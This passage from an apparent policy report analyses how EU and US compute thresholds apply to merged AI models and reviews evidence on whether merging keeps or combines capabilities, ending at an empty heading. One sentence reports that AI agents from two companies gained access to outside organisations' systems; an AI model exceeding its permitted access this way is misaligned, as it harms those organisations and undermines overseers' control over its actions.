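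### Three ways to count one merge

The guidelines contain no worked example of a merge, so the following calculations are original analysis and not the Commission's method. Suppose someone downloads three fine-tunes of the reference model and merges them by task arithmetic. Each fine-tune comes from a different person, who trained it on 1 billion tokens, which took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

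| Compute counted as the modification | FLOP | Share of original training compute | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge arithmetic only | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 10 trillion | No |
| Merge arithmetic and the parents' fine-tuning | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 0.02% | No |
| Merge arithmetic and the whole training history of the two extra parents | 1.44 × 10²⁴ | 200% | Yes |

Counting only the merge arithmetic best fits the phrase "used for the modification". It also makes the criterion useless for merges, because no realistic merge could meet it. The ratio is practically zero whether the merging party combines two nearly identical models or produces a model with quite different abilities.

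Adding the parents' fine-tuning better reflects how much training separates the merged model from the base model. In this example, the total is still only 0.02%, and the merging party would need 5,000 such parents to reach a third. But a merge of more heavily trained parents can meet the criterion. Suppose three developers each train the reference model on another 2 trillion tokens. Each uses about 13% of the original compute, so none meets the criterion. A merge of the three models includes 6 trillion tokens of additional training, or 40%, which meets it. The merging party could then become a provider even though none of the fine-tuners did.

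If whole training histories count, one parent is the original model and all the compute used to train the other two is part of the modification. Each of those two includes the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training, so the total is twice the original compute. With N parents from the same base, the share is roughly (N − 1) × 100%. Even a merge of two models comes to about 100%, so a merge always meets the one-third criterion under this method.

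All three parents share a single pre-training run, but this method counts it three times, once as the original and twice as the modification. If someone averages a model with an exact copy of itself, the weights don't change, yet this method puts the modification at 100% of the original compute. That makes the count hard to defend as an indicator of significant change.

The third count would also conflict with the European Commission's expectation that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional cases. Public hubs hold tens of thousands of merges, and every one with a large enough base model would meet the criterion. That makes the third count the least likely of the three, even though it is the most literal reading of the merging paragraph.

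For a small open model, the choice of count matters less than the percentages suggest. If the third count applied, a merging party that published its model under a free and open-source licence would be exempt from most of the documentation duties and wouldn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities. It would mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The summary might be difficult to write, because a party that has to count the parent models' entire training could hardly leave out their training data, which it has never seen.

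When the parents are systemic-risk models, the open-source exemptions don't apply, and the guidelines presume that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. A merging party that became the provider would have to notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties. The cumulative definition also applies to these models, so the merging paragraph is most likely to affect the one-third test where the duties are heaviest. The second count, which includes each training run once, is probably the most sensible here.

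Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier has to add up the compute from changes made over time, and advises modifiers to keep track of those changes in case they do. If only the merging arithmetic counts, ten successive merges still use almost no compute. If the parents' fine-tuning counts, the total grows with every new parent, and anyone who merges a merged model needs records from everyone who contributed to it. Those records are often missing, since most models on the Hub don't name a parent.

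### Which model is the original?

The one-third criterion assumes that someone starts with a model and changes it. In an equal average of three fine-tunes, none of the three is more clearly the original than the others. The base model they all came from could also count as the original, but a plain average is computed without reading its weights.

For three lightly fine-tuned parents, the choice of which model is the original makes almost no difference to the second count. The modification comes to 0.02% if the base model is the original, since all three fine-tuning runs are included, and 0.013% if one parent is the original, since only the other two runs are.

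The choice can decide the result when one parent has had much more training than the other. Suppose model A is the reference model fine-tuned on 1 billion tokens, and model B is the reference model trained on a further 6 trillion tokens, which took 2.88 × 10²³ FLOP. The merging party averages the two with equal weight.

| Model treated as the original | Training added by the merge | Share of the original's compute | Above one-third? |
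|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | B's further training, 2.88 × 10²³ FLOP | 40% | Yes |
| Model B | A's fine-tuning, 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.005% | No |
| Base model | Both | 40% | Yes |

The merged weights are identical in all three cases. A party that wanted to avoid the duties could describe the merge as a small change to model B, and the guidelines don't rule that out.

The regulator could choose the original by a fixed rule. If it always used the shared base model, the result wouldn't depend on the merging party's description. But B's maker had already exceeded the threshold before the merge, so the merging party would become a provider largely because of B's training. If the regulator instead used the most heavily trained parent, the merging party would answer only for what it added to B. Under that rule, though, the three developers' merge in the earlier example would count as about 24% instead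 of 40% (4 trillion extra tokens on top of 17 trillion), and nobody would become a provider.

### The 10²⁵ presumption

The AI Act's absolute threshold for systemic risk applies to the merged model as a whole, regardless of who modified what. The merging paragraph clearly governs the compute count, but how to count overlapping training is uncertain.

Two models with a common base might each have 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of cumulative training compute, roughly what the formula gives for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Neither model reaches 10²⁵, but adding the two figures gives 1.2 × 10²⁵, which would put a merge of the two in the systemic-risk class.

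But the sum includes the shared pre-training run twice. If S is the compute of that run, the amount that anyone actually used to train the two models is

(6 × 10²⁴) + (6 × 10²⁴) − S

If two parent models each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and share the same pre-training, the merged model's total exceeds 10²⁵ only if pre-training took less than 2 × 10²⁴, a third of each parent's total. In ordinary fine-tunes, pre-training accounts for far more than a third. If it took 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each fine-tuning run took 10²³, the merged model's total is 6.1 × 10²⁴, and the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply. The presumption would apply if pre-training took only 1.5 × 10²⁴ and each developer then added 4.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵.

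The guidelines don't specify which count is correct. Counting the shared run once seems a much better reading, because the Act refers to the amount of computation "used" for training, and the developer used it only once. Double counting would also give odd results for ordinary engineering. A company that averaged the last ten checkpoints of a single training run would have to count almost ten times the compute it used.

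A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a merge that passed 10²⁵ only because of double counting would have a good case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

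The notification procedure fits merging poorly. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it, and under the guidelines they should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run starts. A merge requires no such planning, and someone with two suitable models on a hard disk could produce a model above the threshold in an afternoon. To know this, they would need the compute figures for both parents and for the shared run, and under the guidelines their estimate should be accurate within 30%. They would also have to establish whether they were the provider.

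### Developers that merge their own models

The guidelines mention merging in one other place (July paragraph 23), where they list it with distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and all later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model.

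A company that merges two of its own fine-tunes from one pre-training run hasn't created a new model, so the one-third criterion doesn't apply. If Moonshot AI's long-reasoning and short-answer models came from the same run, merging them would count as further development of the same model. The company would still have to keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model had systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk after the merge. It would also have to keep counting training compute, because later development can take a model past 10²⁵ FLOP.

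The Commission's earlier working documents also applied the one-third threshold to original providers, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). Under the published version, an original provider's model counts as new only after a new large pre-training run.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance think there is an argument that an older model keeps the 2027 deadline even if its provider modifies it. Endal and colleagues consider it unclear which deadline applies when someone else modifies the model significantly. That person might have duties immediately, while the original provider still has months to prepare.

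Under the lifecycle rule, the legal status of a merge depends on who performs it. Suppose a developer publishes a model and two other people fine-tune it. If the developer downloads both fine-tunes and averages them, the result counts, under the guidelines' wording, as a continuation of the developer's own model. If a student averages the same fine-tunes, the student is a downstream modifier and has to consider the one-third criterion, even though the resulting file could be identical to the developer's.

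This makes some sense, because the developer is already responsible for its model throughout the lifecycle, while the student may have no obligations. But the rule leaves at least one case unresolved. A developer might merge models from two of its own pre-training runs, using a method that matches their internal units. Each run began a separate lifecycle, and the guidelines don't specify which one the merged model belongs to.

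### Amendments, threshold review and enforcement

The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act when it came into force on 27 July 2026, but it doesn't affect any of these calculations. It amends Article 50 and Article 56(6) but nothing between them, so Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk classification and the main duties of model providers, are unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, another law firm's summary, confirms that the regulation doesn't suspend or postpone the obligations for general-purpose models.

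The Omnibus strengthened a related rule for high-risk AI systems, the finished products that the Act regulates separately from models. When someone else takes over as the provider of such a system, the first provider generally has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. The rule applies only to systems, although a merging party that had to assess its model would need much the same help from the makers of the parent models.

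The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states on updating it that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which might have helped in cases where compute is a poor measure of that risk.

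Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. Raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP would leave the example of the two 70-billion-parameter models below the threshold, since even the double count is only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also loosen the one-third test for anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model of unknown compute, because the substitute threshold is a third of the main one.

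The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman described the Act as "fully enforced" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

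The EU AI Office's best-known requests concern the largest developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes questions to the two companies after their AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents. There is no sign yet of a case about a downstream modifier. The first is likely to involve fine-tuning, because the compute ratio has an agreed meaning there. Developers who merge models may therefore wait some time for a ruling on how to count their compute.

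## American compute thresholds and developers' own triggers for retesting

American rules set their main threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The 8-billion-parameter reference model was trained with less than a hundredth of that compute, so merges of its fine-tunes fall outside all of these rules. The harder cases involve a base model near or above 10²⁶ FLOP. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

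### SB 1047 and its derivatives

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill dealt with modified models more explicitly than any American law since. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in the legislation archive AGORA, would have applied to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

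A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is 30% of the original compute for a model that only just passed 10²⁶, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes a clause from an earlier draft under which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute.

Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative". The category included unmodified copies, copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", copies fine-tuned with less compute than the threshold, and copies "combined with other software".

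A plain merge would probably have counted as a derivative. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", and averaging two sets of weights involves no data. A merge would therefore be a post-training modification unrelated to fine-tuning, although a lawyer might object that merging fine-tuned models is related to fine-tuning. A merge could also qualify under the clause on other software, because elsewhere the bill uses the phrase "other software, including other models".

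Read literally, the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies covers only fine-tuning that costs more than $10 million, which matters for some merges. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites an estimate of about $100 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. At that price, the clause would start to apply at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A July 2024 summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner lists the category without a minimum cost, so the minimum may be a drafting error.

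A merge that uses evolutionary search or Fisher-weighted averaging relies on example data, so someone could call it fine-tuning. It would then no longer be "unrelated to fine-tuning", and it would cost far too little to count as a fine-tuned copy. Only the clause on other software would still make it a derivative.

### Who would have owned a merge under SB 1047

The developer of a covered model also had duties concerning its derivatives. Before training, it had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would stop the model and its derivatives from causing such harm. If the risk remained unreasonable, it couldn't release the model. The merging party had none of these duties because it hadn't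 trained a covered model or spent enough on fine-tuning one.

So if a student had merged three hobbyists' fine-tunes of one company's covered model, that company would have been the default owner. It would have owed reasonable care, mostly before it released the weights, and its duty to be able to shut models down would have covered only derivatives it controlled. Default ownership would not by itself have made the company liable for whatever the student did.

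The bill was harder to apply when a merged model's parents had different owners. Suppose company A trains a covered model and company B fine-tunes it with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $40 million. B's version is a new covered model with B as its developer. If a student averages B's model with a light fine-tune of A's, the result is arguably a derivative of both. The bill had no rule for dividing responsibility between A and B, but their duties don't conflict, and each could have owed a duty of care over its own model's derivatives.

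The bill excluded harm from a covered model combined with another model or program, unless the covered model had materially helped the other part to cause it. After an accident involving a merge of two companies' models, each company would have argued that the other's weights supplied the dangerous ability. Inspecting the merged file wouldn't settle the argument, because averaging mixes both parents' values into nearly every weight. An investigator would have to test the parents separately, and if neither could do the harmful thing alone, both companies probably contributed. The bill also required reasonable care to make derivatives' actions attributable to those derivatives, which gets harder once someone has blended two companies' weights.

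A merged model could still have had no developer responsible for it. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that fine-tuning counted only if the starting model was already covered. If one firm trained a base model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and two other firms each trained it further with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, none of the three models would be covered on that reading. A merge of the two fine-tuned versions would then not count as a derivative of any covered model, although 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training went into it.

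### What SB 53 counts

California's current law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), has no category for derivative models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

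"Material modifications" is broad enough to cover a merge that noticeably changes a model. Unlike SB 1047's definition of fine-tuning, the phrase doesn't depend on new data. But the law counts the computing used for the modification itself, and a merge's arithmetic uses very little, so counting the merge as a material modification barely changes the total.

Counting the parent models' fine-tuning could change the outcome. The law counts modifications that "the developer" applies, which suggests one developer working on one earlier model. If unrelated developers made the parents, the wording gives little support for adding their fine-tuning to the merging party's total. The law has no equivalent of the EU paragraph that counts the compute behind merged weights.

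The definition of a frontier developer is narrower still. It covers only someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ specification. Suppose a base model with 400 billion parameters took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and each of two fine-tunes took another 8 × 10²⁴. Each fine-tune then has a total of 9.8 × 10²⁵, just under 10²⁶. The table applies the definition to a merge of the two. Like the EU examples, the calculation is this report's own.

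| Who trained the models and who merged them | Compute the merging party used | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| One company trained the base and both fine-tunes, then merged them | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Probably |
| The base model's developer merged two fine-tunes by other people | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| A student merged two fine-tunes from a public hub | 2.4 × 10¹² | No |

In the first row, a merge takes the company over the threshold because the merged model combines two fine-tuning runs, while each parent had only one. The law counts "any" later fine-tuning and both runs shaped the final weights, which answers the possible objection that each run modified a separate model. A merge can therefore push a company over an American compute threshold, at least when that company did all the training.

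If the base model had instead taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the student's merge would arguably be a frontier model, because the original training run counts no matter who carried it out. The student still wouldn't be a frontier developer, so the maker of a frontier model can have no duties under SB 53. The company that published the base model keeps its own duties. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software", so a large developer should consider foreseeable merges when it assesses the risks of a release, but it has no express duty to assess each merge that others make later.

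A company that already counts as a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys "a new frontier model", and that phrase doesn't require the company to have trained the model itself. If such a company merged two versions of a competitor's open frontier model and released the result, it would probably have to publish a report, even though the merge used almost no compute.

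### The revenue test

SB 53's heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report on risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents.

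The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A hobbyist or start-up that qualified as a frontier developer through a merge would have reporting duties but would not face those fines. The revenue test rarely affects merging parties, because the compute definition already excludes them. If California began to count parent models' training compute, some start-ups would become frontier developers, but the revenue test would exempt most of them from the main obligations.

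### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act began with different definitions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost over $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost over $5 million. The distillation clause addressed the transfer of a large model's abilities without repeating its training. A merge can also transfer abilities this way, but it isn't distillation, and no ordinary merge costs $5 million.

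An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced both the cost condition and the distillation clause with a new definition. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, says the definition's wording is nearly identical to California's. The article notes that later training can now push a model across the threshold even if the first run didn't. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

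New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rules as SB 53 on what counts toward the compute threshold and who is a frontier developer, and the same $500 million revenue test. Its fines are higher, at up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, which would cover a good deal of experimental merging.

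Another clause preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. The developer of a base model could use it to blame whoever merged the model, although the act gives that person no safety duties. The act requires a disclosure only from large frontier developers, although one sentence about registration penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a disclosure on file. The act doesn't define "large frontier model".

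Illinois followed with its own act in July 2026. The act also uses a $500 million revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill's engrossed text, from the Illinois General Assembly, counts the same things towards the 10²⁶ threshold but defines the developer more loosely, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification. It lacks California's phrase about what "the person has used". Someone could argue that a person who merges models relies on the original run's compute, but that person must still "train" the model, and averaging finished weights does not seem like training.

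### Federal rules and pending changes

No federal statute fills the gap. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. The Trump administration's order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, according to Crowell & Moring, lets the director of the National Security Agency set the compute figure.

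Several bills are before Congress or in draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July. The bill largely follows the states' formula. The July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) counts compute from the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification the developer applies". As in California, a merge might be a substantial modification but add almost nothing to the total. The bill also sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. A summary from the same office sets the large tier at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditure, which no hobbyist and few start-ups could reach.

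The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, might at least clarify the vocabulary by defining "material modification," which SB 53 and RAISE leave undefined.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release; and a draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None would override stronger state laws. All three could let the government block dangerous models, but how far that power extended to merged models would depend on which models and developers each bill covered.

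Two 2026 California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November the Governor's office published non-binding recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A standard that applied to every AI company could cover a firm that only merges models, though probably not a student who does the same.

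A nearer opportunity is the review required by SB 53. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider whether people can tell before training or deployment if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations count against adding up the parent models' compute, because whoever merges the models often can't find those figures.

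### When developers retest their own models

The largest developers had their own compute triggers before any of these state laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the trigger at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

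An internal merge would never have reached those multiples in raw FLOP. If a company merges two fine-tunes that each used 1% of the pre-training compute, the total rises from 1.01 to 1.02 times pre-training. But effective compute also counts better methods. It is roughly the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Davidson and colleagues, cited by Heim and Koessler, estimate that some post-training improvements are equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute. A merge with a gain at the low end of that range would have passed Anthropic's and OpenAI's multiples.

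A developer that estimated effective compute from general performance could miss a merge that improved one hazardous skill and left the others unchanged. Anthropic's October 2024 revision partly addressed this by tying the fourfold figure to automated tests in risk-relevant areas. The time limits were a more reliable safeguard because they required new tests however little compute the changes had used. But a merge made the day after one round of tests could have been in use for months before the next.

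Those multiples matter much less now. OpenAI dropped its own in April 2025 and applied its framework to every frontier model it planned to release, and to agent systems that substantially advanced the frontier. SB 53 then gave developers' own criteria legal force. It requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new transparency report, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

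This trigger contains no compute figure, so a merge can set it off. If a company merges a checkpoint that is much better at writing code into a frontier model it has already released, and the change is substantial by the company's own criteria, it must publish a report before releasing the new version. The report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. But because the company writes the criteria, it could define a substantial modification by added training compute, and the merge would again fall outside the rule.

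A model's first release requires a report even if the developer merges models just beforehand. The report must summarize the assessments that the company's framework calls for, but the law doesn't expressly require the company to run them on the final weights. A developer could test several checkpoints, average their weights and rely on the earlier results, unless its framework requires tests after the last change.

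Merges that never leave the company fall under a separate duty. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The schedule doesn't depend on compute, and the duty doesn't require a new test of every internal merge.

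## Whether merging can add or recombine hazardous capabilities

A developer that relies on tests of the parent models assumes that the merged model has no hazardous capabilities that the parents lack. Hazardous capabilities are abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as skill in biological or cyber attacks. Most evidence on merging comes from harmless skills like arithmetic and summarising, so it applies to hazardous ones only by analogy.

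### Three claims and how to measure them

People who worry about merging may mean that a merged model could keep a hazardous capability one parent already had, combine capabilities that different parents held separately, or outperform every parent at the same task.

To measure how much of a skill a merge keeps, an evaluator needs three scores on the same test:

share kept = (merged model − base model) / (specialist parent − base model)

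If the base model scores 30%, the specialist 70% and the merge 60%, the merge keeps three-quarters of the specialist's gain over the base model. Without the base model's score, nobody could tell how much of the 60% came from the specialist.

A merged model that combines its parents' skills has to do well on each parent's speciality, so the relevant score is its lowest. A stricter test uses tasks that need both skills at once and that neither parent can do. A model can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, it may know chemistry and speak Italian but explain chemistry badly in Italian.

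To show that a merged model exceeds its parents, researchers have to show that it beats the best parent on a single kind of task by more than chance would explain. A higher average across several subjects isn't enough. Suppose one parent scores 90% in mathematics and 30% in Italian, and the other scores the reverse. Both average 60%. A merged model that scores 75% in each subject has a higher average than either parent, but it is worse than the first parent at mathematics and the second at Italian.

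### Keeping a parent's skills

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned specialists for eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, merged two to eight at a time, and divided each merged model's score by the specialist's. Merges of 8-billion-parameter specialists built from the plain pre-trained model had a relative score of 0.66 with two specialists and 0.39 with eight. When the specialists were built from a version already trained to follow instructions, the scores were 0.91 and 0.86. At 64 billion parameters, merges of instruction-tuned specialists nearly matched the specialists themselves with all four merging methods tested.

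These ratios probably overstate how much the merges kept, because they don't subtract what the base model could already do before specialisation. The trend with size is still worrying for anyone who hopes merging destroys dangerous skills. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar trend. In merges of nine specialist models, the average prediction error fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion, though larger models predict text better even without merging.

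*Model Merging* reports that merging specialists trained until they stopped improving gave no better results than merging specialists trained for a single pass through their data. A parent trained very heavily on a dangerous subject may therefore lose much of its advantage over a more lightly trained one when merged.

Plain averaging also dilutes skills that only one parent has. In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that other researchers had made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The coding agent differed from the base model in only 3.2% of its weights, the tool-using agent in 46.2% and the long-memory agent in 54.3%. When Yuan's team cut the weight changes unique to one agent to a third of their size, as averaging three agents does, that agent's performance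 in its own field dropped sharply.

The researchers fixed this dilution by averaging only the changes that the agents had in common and keeping the unique ones at full strength or slightly more. The merged model outscored both the original agents and models merged by other methods on 9 of 12 tasks. An automated cyberattack would also need coding and tool-use skills, so dilution isn't a dependable safeguard.

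The closest test in a hazardous field comes from the security company Trend Micro. In *Primus*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two passes through about 2.8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, and then on a small set of instructions. This further training took roughly 0.04% of the original compute by the 6PD formula. It improved the model's knowledge of security but made it worse at conversation, so the team merged the further-trained model with the original in a ratio of 75 to 25.

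On a test of matching software vulnerabilities to their underlying type, the original model scored 59.1%, the specialist 66.6% and the merged model 66.2%, so the merged model kept about 95% of the specialist's gain. It also recovered most of the conversational ability the specialist had lost, scoring 8.29 out of 10 on a standard test, against 7.91 for the specialist and 8.35 for the original. But the security tests measured only knowledge and analysis, not the ability to break into systems.

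### Joining skills from different parents

The best-known demonstration that merging can combine skills is the Japanese mathematics model that Akiba, Shing and colleagues describe in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). They tested it on 250 word problems in Japanese and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese, so the test required both mathematics and Japanese.

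| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Two English mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| Merge of all three, after a search for the best coefficients | 52.0% |
| The same merge, with layers from the Japanese parent added | 55.2% |
| TIES merge without a search | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES merge without a search | 35.2% |
| Layer stacking without a search | 0% |

Some of the gain may just be mathematical ability that the English parents had but couldn't express in Japanese. Even so, the merge beat ordinary fine-tuning, which reached at most 43.2% when the researchers trained the parents on the 1,069 practice questions they had used for the search. The merges made without a search show that the combination can easily fail.

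*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares merging with sexual reproduction, which can combine useful traits from two parents in one offspring. Gilestro trained separate adapters for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, then merged them. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the merges averaged 0.87 across the three subjects, compared with 0.81 for the best specialist. At 0.5 billion parameters, only the merged models were competent in all three. In a repeat with a model from a different laboratory, the merge scored 0.32 on its weakest subject, and the best specialist scored 0.13 on its own weakest. This is good evidence that merging combines skills, but the averages don't show that a merge beats a specialist at the specialist's own subject.

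On harder puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter merge scored 0.41 overall, no better than the best specialist, although it still did better on its weakest subject.

*LatentSkill* (2026) merged two skills of an agent that carries out tasks in a simulated household. After the merge, the agent succeeded in 25 of 31 attempts, up from 21, and still completed every task it had completed before. However, 31 attempts are too few to support a strong conclusion.

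Joining separate facts seems to be much harder. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on invented facts about who is married to whom and another on where the spouses live. They combined the two adapters and asked questions that required facts from both. Accuracy stayed below 10% on models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

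Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a proof for a simplified one-layer model. An adapter that stores a fact changes the model's output for questions like those in its training data. A two-part question partly resembles the training questions of both adapters, so the combined model mixes their answers instead of first finding the spouse and then looking up where that person lives.

Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model, when both adapters' training data included worked two-step examples about other people. It still rose to between 43.1% and 92.2% when the examples were about different relationships, such as who studied where. These scores came from a method that chooses between adapters for each input, so plain averaging might do worse.

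The experiment used made-up facts that were absent from the base model's training data. Real scientific knowledge is usually at least partly present in a base model, which probably makes it easier to combine through merging. But the study is a good reason not to assume that merging two models that each contain a different half of some dangerous knowledge will produce a model that contains all of it.

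### Exceeding every parent

Several merged models have reportedly beaten all their parents on the same test. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) cites a TIES merge of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics and coding models that outperformed both on reasoning benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues' merged agents are another example.

A merged model can outperform both of its parents even when neither is a specialist. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models in varying proportions. On MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic questions, the base version of Gemma-3-12B scored 42.4% and the instruction-tuned version 39.8%, but the best merge scored 44.3%. The researchers don't have a mathematical theory of why this happens.

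Merged models can also improve at tasks that none of their parents were trained for. Yadav and colleagues found that when they merged more than six large instruction-tuned specialists, the merged model handled unfamiliar tasks better than a single model trained on all the specialists' data. An evaluator who tested a merged model only on its parents' specialities would miss these improvements.

Most of these gains are modest, and the improvement on MMLU-Pro was under two percentage points. The largest gain, in the Japanese mathematics experiment, came from combining two skills that the task needed. These results give no evidence that merging turns weak models into highly capable ones.

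### The WMDP results

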